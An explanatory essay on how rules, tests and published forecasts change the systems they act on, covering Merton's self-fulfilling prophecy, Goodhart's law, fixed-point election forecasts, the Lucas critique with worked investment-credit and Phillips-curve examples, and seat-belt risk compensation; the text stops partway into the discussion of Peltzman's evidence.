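# How interventions change the systems they target, and what that means for policy and AI oversight

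## How acting on a system can change it

People who set a rule, run a test or publish a forecast usually estimate its effect by assuming that the system it acts on will keep behaving as before. Often the system changes in response, which can shrink, cancel or reverse the effect. Economists, sociologists and statisticians have each described this problem under their own names, and it has since come up in medicine, pest control and AI oversight.

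A teacher wants to know how many French words her class knows, so every Friday she tests twenty words from a list of two hundred at the back of the textbook. In the first week the score is a fair guide, because a pupil who knows most of the listed words probably knows most other common words too. By the fifth week the pupils have found the list, and they learn it by heart. Their scores go up, but they read French no better than they would have otherwise.

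The quiz is an *intervention*, meaning a rule, test, published forecast, treatment or training step that someone applies to a system to change, measure or predict it. The pupils are its *target*, meaning the people, firms, organisms or AI models an intervention acts on. The quiz is also a *static policy*, because the teacher fixed it in advance and assumed her pupils would study as they always had. Learning the list is an *adaptive response*, a change in the target's behaviour or make-up that the intervention causes.

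Some of the change in a target would have happened without the intervention, which is called *drift*. The pupils, for example, would have learned some French between September and December without the quiz. Drift and the response to the quiz both raise scores, but they call for different remedies. The teacher needs a harder quiz to deal with drift, and words that the pupils cannot look up beforehand to deal with the response.

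Suppose a teacher uses test scores to sort her class into two groups and gives the top group harder books. By summer the top group reads better, partly because the scores determined who got the harder books. This is an example of *reflexivity*, a two-way relation in which beliefs about a system, or measures of it, change the system they describe.

### Predictions that change the outcome

The best-known account of reflexivity comes from the sociologist Merton (1948). *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* describes an invented bank in 1932 that is solvent, with much of its money readily available. When a rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors who believe it queue to withdraw their money. The queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes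 the false idea come true. He added that the prophet will afterwards cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start.

Merton was mainly concerned with race. White trade unionists in America kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and out of work after the First World War, thousands of Black workers did take jobs at firms whose regular workers were on strike, and the unionists took this as confirmation of their belief. Within a single industry, every observation fitted that belief. But Merton wrote that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had admitted them. He gave no figures, but this comparison is the right kind of evidence because it shows how the same target behaves under a different policy.

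Merton discussed the opposite case only in a footnote. He called it the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail. Most writers now call it a self-defeating prediction. For example, a warning of heavy traffic on Friday evening defeats itself if it leads enough drivers to leave on Thursday. Later authors have renamed the general idea several times; *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among the new names.

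An intervention can change a system even if nothing in the system understands it. A population of insects, for example, can change in response to an insecticide. Predictions are different because they need an audience able to understand them. Merton thought predictions could change outcomes only in human affairs, and noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

*Goodhart's law* describes the problem as it applies to measures. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He was writing about British monetary policy, where a statistical relation between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy had broken down just as the authorities began to rely on it.

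Writing in 1976 about how to evaluate social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight a numerical indicator carries in decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the process it is meant to monitor. School achievement tests, one of his examples, are good indicators under ordinary teaching but become poor ones when the score is the aim of the teaching. In the same year, Robert Lucas traced a similar breakdown in economic policy models to people's expectations, which change when policy does.

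### An election forecast that moves votes

Whether a forecaster can allow for the response in advance is partly a question of arithmetic. Take an election in which voters are drawn to a candidate who looks strong. If the published forecast of her vote share is p, her actual share turns out to be

0.40 + 0.25p.

In an invented example, a candidate gets 40% of the vote plus one point for every four points in a pollster's published forecast. If the pollster publishes 50%, she gets 40% + 12.5% = 52.5%, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. A forecast p that stays correct after publication must equal the result it produces: p = 0.40 + 0.25p, so 0.75p = 0.40 and p ≈ 53.3%. A forecast or policy that remains correct after the target has responded to it is called a *fixed point*.

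A pollster who did not know the formula could still find a forecast that matches the result it produces, by using each result as the next forecast. Publishing 52.5% leads to a result of 53.1%, and publishing 53.1% leads to 53.3%. Each correction reduces the error to a quarter of its previous size because the response curve has a slope of one quarter.

The slope might be quite different, and might even have the opposite sign. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe voters shifting towards leading parties (the bandwagon effect) or trailing ones (the underdog effect), and note that published studies disagree about how strong both effects are. Suppose a strong underdog effect makes the vote share 1.25 − 1.5p, where p is the published forecast and the share is capped at 0 and 100%. A forecast of 50% comes true. But a pollster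 who starts at 52% gets 47%, then publishes 47% and gets 54.5%, then publishes 54.5% and gets 43.3%. Each correction increases the error by half, until the forecasts swing between 0 and 100%. This simple method of repeated correction works only near a fixed point where the slope is between −1 and 1.

If the curve relating the outcome to the forecast has a break in it, there may be no correct forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example that is easy to adapt to the election. Suppose the candidate's supporters make an extra effort when the forecast is 50% or lower and relax when it is higher, so that she finishes one point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Every published forecast is then wrong by one point. For example, she gets 51% if the forecast is 50%, and 50% if it is 51%.

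### Whether a correct forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are impossible in general, because the forecaster would allow for the public's reaction, the public would react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. Two replies published in 1954 used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology. Herbert Simon applied it to election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, applied it to a commodity market, where suppliers act on the price they expect and a published forecast changes that expectation.

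A forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the result. For a single quantity, a graph can show this, with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100%. The forecast is correct wherever the response curve meets the diagonal on which the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because the result cannot fall below 0, and ends on or below it because the result cannot exceed 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this to several quantities at once.

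This argument holds whether or not the pollster's corrections settle on a number. The philosopher Roger Buck thought they had to settle, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, wrote that he had misunderstood their theorem. The steep underdog curve supports their reply. 50% is a correct forecast there, but a pollster who starts at any other figure and corrects step by step will never reach it.

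The theorem does not show how to find the correct forecast. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster in the 1954 model has to know the whole response curve, including how far the public will believe the forecast. In the bandwagon election, suppose voters believe the pollster only half as much as expected, so that the candidate's share is 0.40 + 0.125p. The pollster publishes 53.3%, which would have come true if voters had believed it as much as expected, but the candidate gets 46.7%. The correct forecast was 45.7%, so the pollster has predicted the wrong winner. Palacio-Vera also cites a model by Rothschild (1964) of a farm market in which prices swing from season to season. Under certain stability conditions, the swings die down with a perfect public forecast, but with an imperfect one the price never reaches equilibrium.

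In Palacio-Vera's own model, whether a public forecast can be correct depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. By his analysis, the 1954 result holds only where hermits make up a sizeable share of the group. In such a group, a public forecast can become correct as people revise their expectations after each miss, even if the forecaster does not know how much they believe the forecasts. Where nearly everyone is a tracker, a fully believed forecast can come true even though no correct private forecast was possible, and the forecaster's difficulty is being believed.

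The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 to the use of Brouwer's theorem, because it requires continuous quantities and votes come in whole numbers. John Barrow of the University of Sussex made the same objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, saying that the theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. Mathematically, they are right. Suppose a candidate in an electorate of 1,000 gets one vote more than forecast whenever the forecast is 500 or lower, and one vote fewer whenever it is higher. Every possible forecast will then be wrong.

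She makes the forecast wrong by only one vote, though, which is too small an error to matter to a pollster. In a large electorate, the expected vote share can also change smoothly with the forecast even when each person's vote does not. The objection therefore seems to matter less for vote shares than for cases where many people switch at the same threshold or the forecast only names a winner. For example, if voters in a two-candidate race always abandon whichever candidate the pollster names, either forecast will be wrong.

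*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), another critique from the same year, argues that Simon's proof rests less on mathematics than on a prior view of society, in which people's reactions to social knowledge are a minor irregularity to correct for. This criticism seems fair, though limited, because the theorem assumes a stable response curve, and whether people have one is an empirical question.

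Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. His main result is that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

### What a randomised forecast can do, and why it may not be wanted

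Perdomo reopened the question under different assumptions. The forecaster makes many forecasts instead of one, does not know the response curve, and may choose between forecasts at random. Each person has fixed characteristics, such as age and smoking history, and receives a forecast. The chance of the outcome may depend on both in any way, including with sudden jumps. Perdomo requires the forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that the outcome occurs in 30% of the cases given a 30% chance, for example. This must hold both overall and on a chosen list of checks, such as within age groups.

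He proves that a forecaster can always achieve this, to any accuracy, given enough cases. The method borrows algorithms that make forecasts one at a time and keep their accumulated errors small even when an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. They therefore also work when the public merely responds to the forecasts. After n rounds the forecaster has n forecasting rules, and for each new case picks one of them at random. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n, so a tight guarantee takes many cases. By one of the paper's bounds, for a single check at 95% confidence, 10,000 cases guarantee an average error within about 8 percentage points, and a million cases within about 0.8. Actual errors may well be smaller.

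On the broken curve, a forecaster can use the trick by forecasting exactly 50% half of the time and slightly over 50% the other half. The first forecast is one percentage point too low and the second is one point too high, so the average forecast matches the average result. If the two values are close enough, any check that varies smoothly with the forecast will detect almost no error. But each forecast is still off by a point, and a check restricted to forecasts of exactly 50% would detect that.

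The theorem also requires many cases from one population and, for the final rule, a response that stays the same. Risk scores for patients or pupils meet these conditions much better than a national election does.

Perdomo's second result is that a calibrated forecast can be a bad one. If the same broken curve now gives the probability that some event happens, forecasts at about 50% are calibrated, because the event happens half the time. But they don't distinguish the cases where it happens from those where it doesn't, and their average squared error is 0.25, effectively the worst possible here. A forecast of 0% would have made the event happen in 1% of cases, and a forecast of 100% would have made it happen in 99%, so either would have had an average squared error of 0.01.

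The calibrated forecaster cannot notice this from the records. Perdomo calls a forecast *performatively stable* if no other forecast does better on the data that result from using it. He calls it *performatively optimal* if no other forecast does better when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce. His calibrated forecasts are stable but not necessarily optimal. Hospitals that retrain a risk model on records the model has already shaped can make the same mistake.

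The example is extreme because the forecast alone decides nearly everything. It proves that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. If the event in the example is a pupil dropping out of school, forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that keeps the pupil in school.

### Routes of response, and how to measure them

Published forecasts act through what people believe. Interventions of other kinds can change a target in other ways, and four routes come up again and again:

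- Anticipation: the target responds now because it expects a rule to apply in future, as shoppers do when they stock up before a tax rise.
- Gaming: the target meets a measure without serving the purpose for which someone set it, as the French pupils did.
- Selection: the variants that survive an intervention multiply, with no foresight on anyone's part, as bacteria do when a few of them happen to withstand an antibiotic.
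- Feedback through data: the use of a model alters the data on which people later test or retrain it. Police who patrol where a model predicts crime will record more crime there.

The *offset* measures how much of the predicted effect the response removes, so that cases as different as these can be compared. It is one minus the ratio of the actual effect to the effect predicted with behaviour held fixed. If engineers expect a safety rule to save 100 lives a year with behaviour unchanged, and it saves 70, the offset is 1 − 70/100, or 30%. The offset is negative when the response strengthens the policy (120 lives saved gives −20%) and above 100% when the policy backfires (10 extra deaths gives 110%).

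Both numbers in that ratio can be wrong. Suppose there were 1,000 deaths in the year before the rule and 930 in the year after, so the rule appears to have saved 70 lives. If deaths were already falling by 40 a year, the rule saved only 30 and the offset is 70%. If they were rising by 30 a year, it saved 100 and there was no offset. The engineers' prediction may also have been wrong for reasons unrelated to behaviour. If they had predicted 80 lives saved instead of 100, the same 70 would give an offset of 12.5%. A before-and-after count cannot separate a trend that was already under way from people's response to the rule, so researchers look at what happened in places or groups that did not get the rule. Merton made a similar comparison between industries whose unions had admitted Black workers and those whose unions had not.

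## Lucas's critique: an investment tax credit and the Phillips curve

By the late 1960s, economists were using large sets of equations to predict what a tax cut or a change in interest rates would do. One equation related household spending to income, another related business investment to taxes, and others covered wages and prices. Economists fitted the equations to past data, then entered a proposed policy and calculated the result.

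Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such exercises gave "no useful information as to the actual consequences" of alternative policies. In his view, more accurate estimates would not fix this, because even if the equations described the economy perfectly before a change of policy, different equations would describe it afterwards.

### Equations that hold only under the old policy

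Lucas wrote the standard method as a single formula:

y(next period) = F(y, x, θ, ε).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is everything decided outside the equations, including policy, and ε is a random shock. The letter θ is a list of numbers that describe behaviour, such as the share of each extra dollar of income that households spend. To compare two policies, economists put a different path for x into the formula for each and kept θ the same.

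The trouble is where θ comes from. It sums up people's *decision rules*, meaning the regular ways in which they turn what they know and expect into action. A household's rule for spending suits the pattern of income it is used to. If a policy changes the pattern, a different rule will suit the household better, and θ changes. Lucas therefore described policy by a rule as well, with settings λ, and replaced θ with θ(λ):

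y(next period) = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε).

A change in λ now affects the economy both directly and through people's behaviour. Economists who want to compare policies therefore have to find out how θ varies with λ, rather than rely on a single estimate of θ, however precise.

For example, in Milton Friedman's theory, which Lucas used, households spend a fixed share of their permanent income, roughly the steady income they expect over the long run. They estimate their permanent income from their past incomes, giving recent years more weight. An economist who fits an equation with the same weights will predict their spending well.

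Suppose the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year. Households that believe the announcement raise their estimate of permanent income by the full $1,000 at once. The fitted equation treats the supplement like any other rise in income, as one that might not last. If the weights fall by 30% for each year further back and households discount the future at about 5% a year (both invented figures), the equation predicts only a third of the true effect in the first year and 84% in the fifth. This error eventually disappears, but Lucas showed that if the supplement grows by a constant percentage each year, the prediction can stay too high or too low by a constant proportion for ever.

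Lucas did not claim the idea as his own. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, by the historians Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), traces it to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. In 1938 Frisch criticised Jan Tinbergen's business-cycle equations because a change in one part of the economy could alter the equations for the other parts. He called this a lack of autonomy. Economists now call a quantity or relationship *policy-invariant* if it stays the same when policy changes. Jacob Marschak in 1953 and Tinbergen in 1956 both discussed policies that change the structure of the economy, but they thought such policies were uncommon, whereas Lucas thought any change in policy would change the structure.

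### Why good forecasts were no defence

Lucas acknowledged that the models forecast the next few quarters well. He then looked at how the forecasters did it. They rarely used data from before 1947, although annual figures back to 1929 were easy to get. They often re-estimated their equations. If an equation's predictions had been too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant by the average error.

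These habits make good sense if θ drifts but little sense if it is fixed, because older data would then only sharpen the estimates. Lucas compared them with a method by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which θ changes by a small random amount each period. Forecasts for the next quarter are accurate because θ has had little time to change. But the small changes add up, and uncertainty about the long run grows without limit. An economist can therefore forecast very well over short periods and know almost nothing about the long-run effects of a policy.

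The teacher with the French quiz can predict next Friday's scores from last Friday's because her pupils will go on learning the same list, but last Friday's scores don't help her predict the results if she stops using the list.

Some economists hoped that behaviour would change slowly enough for the old equations to work for a few quarters after a policy change. Lucas called this hope "both false and misleading". If the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, households barely revise their estimates of their permanent income, so they keep up their spending and the share of after-tax income they spend jumps at once. Even where behaviour does change slowly, the later effects still matter in judging the policy.

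### A tax credit that firms expect to end

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much investment such credits produce, in work that Lucas considered the best of its kind. Their method treated every change in the credit as permanent. But a credit meant to fight a recession is supposed to be temporary, so that firms will invest now instead of later.

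Lucas worked out the difference in algebra, but it is easier to follow in dollars. Take a machine that costs $100, and suppose that the firm's cost of capital is 14% a year and that the machine loses 15% of its value each year. Using it for a year costs the firm $14 in financing and $15 in wear, or $29 in total. (The tax on profits changes all the figures here in the same proportion, so it can be left out.)

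With a permanent 10% credit, the machine costs $90 this year and a new one will cost $90 every year after. The yearly cost falls by a tenth, from $29 to $26.10, so the firm saves $2.90.

If the credit lasts only one year, the firm again pays $90. A year later, 85% of the machine is left, and it is worth $85 because new machines cost $100 again. The firm has spent $12.60 on financing and the machine is worth $5 less than the firm paid, so the total cost is only $17.60 and buying before the credit ends is a bargain.

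The prospect of another credit also leads some firms to delay buying. In the more realistic of his two cases, Lucas supposed that the credit lasts one year on average and stays off for five. In any year without it, there is then a one-in-five chance that it will return the next year. If it does, a firm that has just paid $100 for a machine will own a used one worth $76.50 instead of $85. This possible loss of $8.50 adds $1.70 to the expected cost of buying now, bringing it to $30.70.

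When the credit is switched on, the yearly cost of the machine falls from $30.70 to $17.60, which is 4.5 times the fall in the permanent case. In the model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to the fall in cost, so the effect on investment is also 4.5 times as large. In the extreme case, where the credit comes and goes in alternate years, the effect is about 7 times as large.

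| What firms expect | Yearly cost with credit off | Yearly cost with credit on | Fall in cost | Compared with standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, then a permanent one (standard method) | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| One year on, five years off on average | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

Here the response, a case of anticipation, strengthens the policy. The offset is 1 − 4.5, or −350%.

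The extra investment comes entirely from firms changing when they buy equipment, though. In the one-year-in-six case, the average yearly cost over a long period is $28.52, which is $0.48 below the cost with no credit. The standard method gives the same average, because a sixth of $2.90 is also $0.48. So firms in the model own no more equipment on average than the standard method predicts, but they buy more of it in years with the credit and less in other years. A government that uses the credit to raise investment in a recession gets far more than it expected, but the long-run increase in equipment is no larger than predicted.

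Lucas offered these ratios only as orders of magnitude. They assume that firms reach their desired stock of equipment within a year, and he expected realistic delays to lower the ratio of 4.5 somewhat. They also assume that firms know the odds of the credit being introduced or withdrawn. But firms had no earlier credits to judge by when the United States introduced the one that Hall and Jorgenson studied, in 1962. Lucas thought its true effect would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out.

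### A trade-off that disappears when governments use it

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study showing that British wages from 1861 to 1957 had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Economists fitted similar curves for other countries, and many took them to mean that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. But Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that a permanent rise in inflation would not change average unemployment. Lucas showed that a stable Phillips curve could appear in the data even if Friedman and Phelps were right.

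Suppose a baker finds that the price of bread is 4% higher than she expected. If only the price of bread has gone up, she gains by baking more. If all prices have gone up by 4%, her costs have risen as well and she gains nothing by baking more. She sees the price of bread long before she learns about prices in general, so she has to guess which has happened.

Her best guess depends on how much each kind of price usually moves. Let σ² be the variance of the general price level around what people expected, and τ² the variance of the price of bread relative to other prices. She should then treat as relative the share

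w = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any surprise. If the two variances are equal, w is one half, and she acts as if bread had become 2% dearer compared with other goods. If β is the percentage by which she raises output for each 1% rise in the relative price, her output goes up by 2β%.

Over the whole economy, relative price changes cancel out, since some goods become dearer while others become cheaper. A surprise in the general price level does not cancel out, because every supplier makes the same mistake at the same time. Total output is therefore

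output = normal output + wβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose that w is one half, β is 1 and people expect inflation of 2%. Output is then 1% above normal in years when inflation is 4%, and 1% below normal in years when it is zero. An economist who plots many such years will find a stable line on which each extra point of inflation goes with an extra half point of output. Going by that line, steady inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above normal. But once suppliers expect 6%, it no longer surprises them and output returns to normal, an offset of 100%.

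The slope of the line also depends on policy. If policy becomes erratic and σ² triples, w falls from a half to a quarter. The baker then attributes most surprises to general inflation, so a given surprise produces half as much extra output as before. The height and slope of the economist's line are therefore both examples of θ(λ).

To test for this, model builders added past inflation to their equations and summed the coefficients to find the long-run effect. Lucas showed that the sum can be misleading. Suppose that half of any rise in inflation normally carries over into the next year, and that suppliers know this. The fitted equation will then have a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.25 on last year's. The sum is 0.25, suggesting that each point of inflation permanently raises output by a quarter point, but a policy of steady, expected inflation would not raise output at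 all.

### Whether the 1970s proved him right

American inflation reached about 12% at the end of 1974 and more than 14% in 1980, and unemployment reached 9% in 1975. Models of the late 1960s had predicted that 4% inflation would go with 4% unemployment. In 1979 Lucas and Thomas Sargent called the result "econometric failure on a grand scale".

According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, most of the economists who had built the models accepted that policy can change behaviour but denied that this was what had gone wrong. Alan Blinder blamed the jump in oil prices that began in October 1973. He argued that the Phillips curve fitted the data again once economists added oil prices to it, and he found no sign that its other coefficients had moved. Lawrence Klein reported that the Wharton model produced rising inflation and rising unemployment together when he put in a rise in food or fuel prices.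 Otto Eckstein ran six kinds of shock through another large model and found that the energy crisis did the most damage. He later concluded that changes of policy regime were a minor source of forecasting errors.

This evidence has some weight, but economists added energy and farming to the Wharton model only after the price rises it was meant to explain. Higher oil prices and higher expected inflation both raise the inflation that accompanies a given level of unemployment, so we cannot tell from the 1970s figures alone which was responsible, and probably both were. In any case, Lucas had written a first draft by April 1973, six months before the oil shock, and the paper barely discusses current events.

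Goutsmedt and colleagues think the paper owed much of its success to a confusion between advice on how to build models for comparing policies and an explanation of the 1970s. If oil caused most of the decade's trouble, the explanation is weaker, but the advice is unaffected.

### Models built on deeper parameters

Most of Lucas's followers responded by building structural models. Economists using these models estimate the factors that determine spending or investment, such as how patient households are or how much a machine produces, instead of fitting a curve to either one directly. These "deep" parameters should be policy-invariant. From them, economists can work out the best decision rule for households and firms under any policy, including one nobody has tried.

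To do that, the economist also has to specify what people expect. Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's forecasts are right on average given what they know. Such expectations are a fixed point, like the correct forecast in the election example.

Many critics who accepted the problem disliked this solution. Franco Modigliani told an interviewer that he had no objection in principle to modelling how people react to policy, but he doubted that most people know what the growth of the money supply means for them. Klein wanted to survey households and firms repeatedly and model their answers. That would replace an assumption with evidence, but Goutsmedt and colleagues note that nobody had a reliable way to combine individual answers into an equation for the whole economy.

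Data can test whether "deep" parameters are stable. *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) compares small models of the American economy from 1966 to 1997 and checks whether each model's parameters changed after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed how it fought inflation. In the backward-looking model, the kind Lucas criticised, output and inflation depend only on past values. The forward-looking models include rational expectations.

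The forward-looking models did worse than the backward-looking one. For the backward-looking model, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 35% of the time if nothing had changed. For the simplest forward-looking model, the chance was practically zero. For a version with more persistent shocks it was 0.15%, though this rose to 11% when Estrella and Fuhrer allowed for the small sample. The simplest model also fitted the data so badly that it predicted falling inflation when inflation was rising. When they estimated the date of the break from the data, even the backward-looking model showed some instability.

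The result shows that a parameter derived from a theory of rational choice can still change when policy changes, because the theory may be wrong about people's aims or expectations. It does not show that people ignore policy. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that economists should test every model for stability before using it to compare policies.

### Why the effect is hard to find in the data

Few economists had looked for evidence of the effect Lucas described. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found "virtually no evidence" supporting the critique. They also cited many studies with evidence against it, in which an equation stayed the same while policy changed, and added their own example, on the demand for money in Britain.

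There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, the policies may not have changed very much. Rudebusch (2002) found in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* that past shifts in American monetary policy were small enough, and plausible economies insensitive enough to them, for backward-looking equations to look stable even if people do look ahead. If so, the old equations are fairly safe for comparing policies within the range already tried. They may still fail for a larger change, which is often the kind a government most wants to know about.

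The other is that the tests are weak. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, tried them on a simulated economy where they knew the answer. The central bank in their model reacted weakly to inflation for 82 quarters and strongly for the next 61, and nothing else changed. They fitted the usual backward-looking equations to both periods, tested for a difference and repeated the exercise 20,000 times.

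The standard test found the break in the equations for output and inflation at most 10% of the time, although the break was always there. A test that raised false alarms at random would have found it 5% of the time. The standard test did poorly because it assumes that the equations' errors are equally large in both periods. A firmer policy also makes the economy calmer, so the errors are smaller in the second period. When Lubik and Surico corrected for this, the test found the break about five times as often. It then worked well for inflation but still poorly for output.

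They report that the same correction reverses the finding of stability in actual American data. But their result depends partly on how drastic the policy change is. In the main experiment, the central bank starts out so lenient that expectations alone can push inflation up or down. When they simulated a move from a firm policy to a firmer one, the correction made less difference. The people in the simulated economy also have rational expectations, so the experiment shows that the tests can miss a real effect, but not how large that effect has been in practice.

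The many findings of "no change" are weak evidence that policy does not affect behaviour. They are somewhat better evidence that ordinary changes in monetary policy have modest effects, at least on the equations economists have tested.

### Comparing rules without a full model

A structural model can be wrong in many places, and a backward-looking model leaves out expectations. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, propose a way to predict the effect of a new policy rule without either kind of model. They start from policy shocks, which are surprise departures from the current rule, such as an interest rate rise that the rule did not prescribe. Economists have long estimated the effects of these shocks.

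An older method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha imitates a new rule by adding a surprise each period, just large enough to move the interest rate to where the new rule would set it. Its weakness is that the people in this exercise keep expecting the old rule, however many times they are surprised.

McKay and Wolf put all the surprises at the start, combining a shock to today's interest rate with news about future rates so that people immediately expect the path of rates the new rule would produce. If people's decisions depend only on that path, and not on the reason for it, they will behave as they would under the new rule.

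An invented example with two quarters shows the difference. Under the current rule, the central bank raises its rate by one point for each point of extra inflation. A rise in costs adds 2 points to inflation in the first quarter and 1 point in the second, and the rate goes up by the same amounts. The bank wants to know what would happen if it raised the rate by two points for each point of inflation. Suppose past data show two things:

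- A surprise rise of one point in this quarter's rate lowers this quarter's inflation by 0.5 points and has no later effect.
- News that next quarter's rate will be one point higher lowers inflation by 0.4 points this quarter and by 0.5 points next quarter.

To make the new rule hold in both quarters, the bank combines a surprise of 0.8 points now with news of 0.5 points for the next quarter. Extra inflation is then 2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.4 points in the first quarter, with the rate up by 2.8, and 0.75 points in the second, with the rate up by 1.5. In both quarters the rate rises by twice as much as inflation. The method of repeated surprises gives 1.5 points for the first quarter instead of 1.4, because it leaves out the effect of expecting a higher rate in the second.

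For a rule that runs over many quarters, the bank would need evidence on many different shocks, and economists have evidence on only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore look for the mixture of shocks that comes closest to the new rule. They used two well-known series of American interest rate shocks, one short-lived and one more gradual, to estimate how a fall in investment would play out under five other rules. They could closely imitate all but one, a rule that holds the interest rate fixed.

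McKay and Wolf's method assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the policy, and it does not suit permanent changes such as a new inflation target. It also fails where people use policy to work out something they cannot see, as in the kind of model behind Lucas's Phillips curve, where a more erratic policy changes how the baker interprets a higher price. The method can therefore help a central bank choose how strongly to react to inflation, but it cannot predict what would happen if the bank aimed for 6% inflation instead of 2%.

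The evidence is also hard to interpret because a policy surprise can carry news of later policy that would have come anyway, as *Control VAR* (2025) points out. Suppose a government pays an unexpectedly large benefit this year because a lasting increase is already on its way. A simple estimate of the effects of this year's surprise would then include the effects of the later payments.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, ask what a policymaker should do when the estimated effects of a policy are uncertain. They use the example of setting American interest rates for the eight quarters from the start of 2006. Assuming the central bank acts through repeated surprises, they calculate that it should have followed a much tighter policy than it did. But the surprises would have to be large for several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe that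 people would keep being surprised.

Getting expectations right does not settle which policy is best. If the bank announces its path in advance, the advice also depends on how the method treats uncertainty in the estimates. Allowing for errors in the estimates leads to advice to tighten moderately and then ease. The common practice of treating the estimates as exact gives advice that differs in shape and sign from the advice it gives for repeated surprises. In Kitagawa and Martinalli's simulations of the announced case, the common practice typically did about three times as badly as the method that allows for errors, measured by the loss that better knowledge would have avoided.

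### Rules that people can learn

Lucas's remedy concerned both how governments act and how economists build models. If a government changes policy through a series of unannounced decisions, people find out gradually, and perhaps notice only that policy has become more erratic. Economists then have no way to estimate beforehand how people will respond. If the government openly discusses a change of rule and people understand it, economists have some hope of predicting the response from how people behaved under earlier rules.

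If an investment tax credit takes effect under known conditions set in the tax code, firms know what to expect, and economists can calculate how they will respond. Lucas saw no reason to think that anyone could calculate the response to one-off credits that a legislature invents in each recession.

Lucas accepted that a skilled official with a free hand might do better than any fixed rule. But nobody could establish this in advance from data, because people would have no stable policy to adapt to. He concluded that governments that want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". Publishing the rule is not enough, because people will plan around it only if they believe the government will keep to it.

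## Seat-belt laws and whether drivers offset them

Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test of whether people adapt to a policy than interest rates do. American states began requiring belt use at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not. Belts protect only people inside a vehicle, so deaths among pedestrians and cyclists can show whether drivers have become less careful.

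*Risk compensation* means taking more risk in response to better protection. Many people call it the Peltzman effect, after the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman, who claimed in 1975 that American car safety standards had saved no lives overall. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits Lester Lave and W. E. Weber with setting out the idea in 1970.

### Why protection can make drivers take more risk

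Peltzman modeled drivers as weighing the time they save by driving faster against the greater chance of injury. A seat belt makes injury less likely at any given speed, so he predicted that drivers who wear one would take more risks.

A hypothetical commuter has a 4 in 1,000 chance of a crash each year, and a crash would do her $100,000 worth of harm on average. Driving faster would save her time worth $60 a year but raise her chance of a crash to 5 in 1,000. The extra risk would cost her $100 a year, so she keeps to her usual speed. If she then gets a seat belt that halves the harm a crash does to her, the extra risk costs her only $50 a year, so she speeds up.

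The driver's expected harm was $400 a year before she had the belt. With the belt, it would fall to $200 if she drove as before, but it falls only to $250, so the offset is 25%. She is still safer than she was, and she gets to work sooner. But the belt doesn't protect pedestrians, and if they are involved in the same share of her crashes as before, the danger to them rises by a quarter.

The theory does not determine how large the offset will be. If driving faster had saved the driver only $40 a year, she would not have changed her speed.

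### Peltzman's evidence

The American standards of the mid to late 1960s required seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, according to Econlib. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices.

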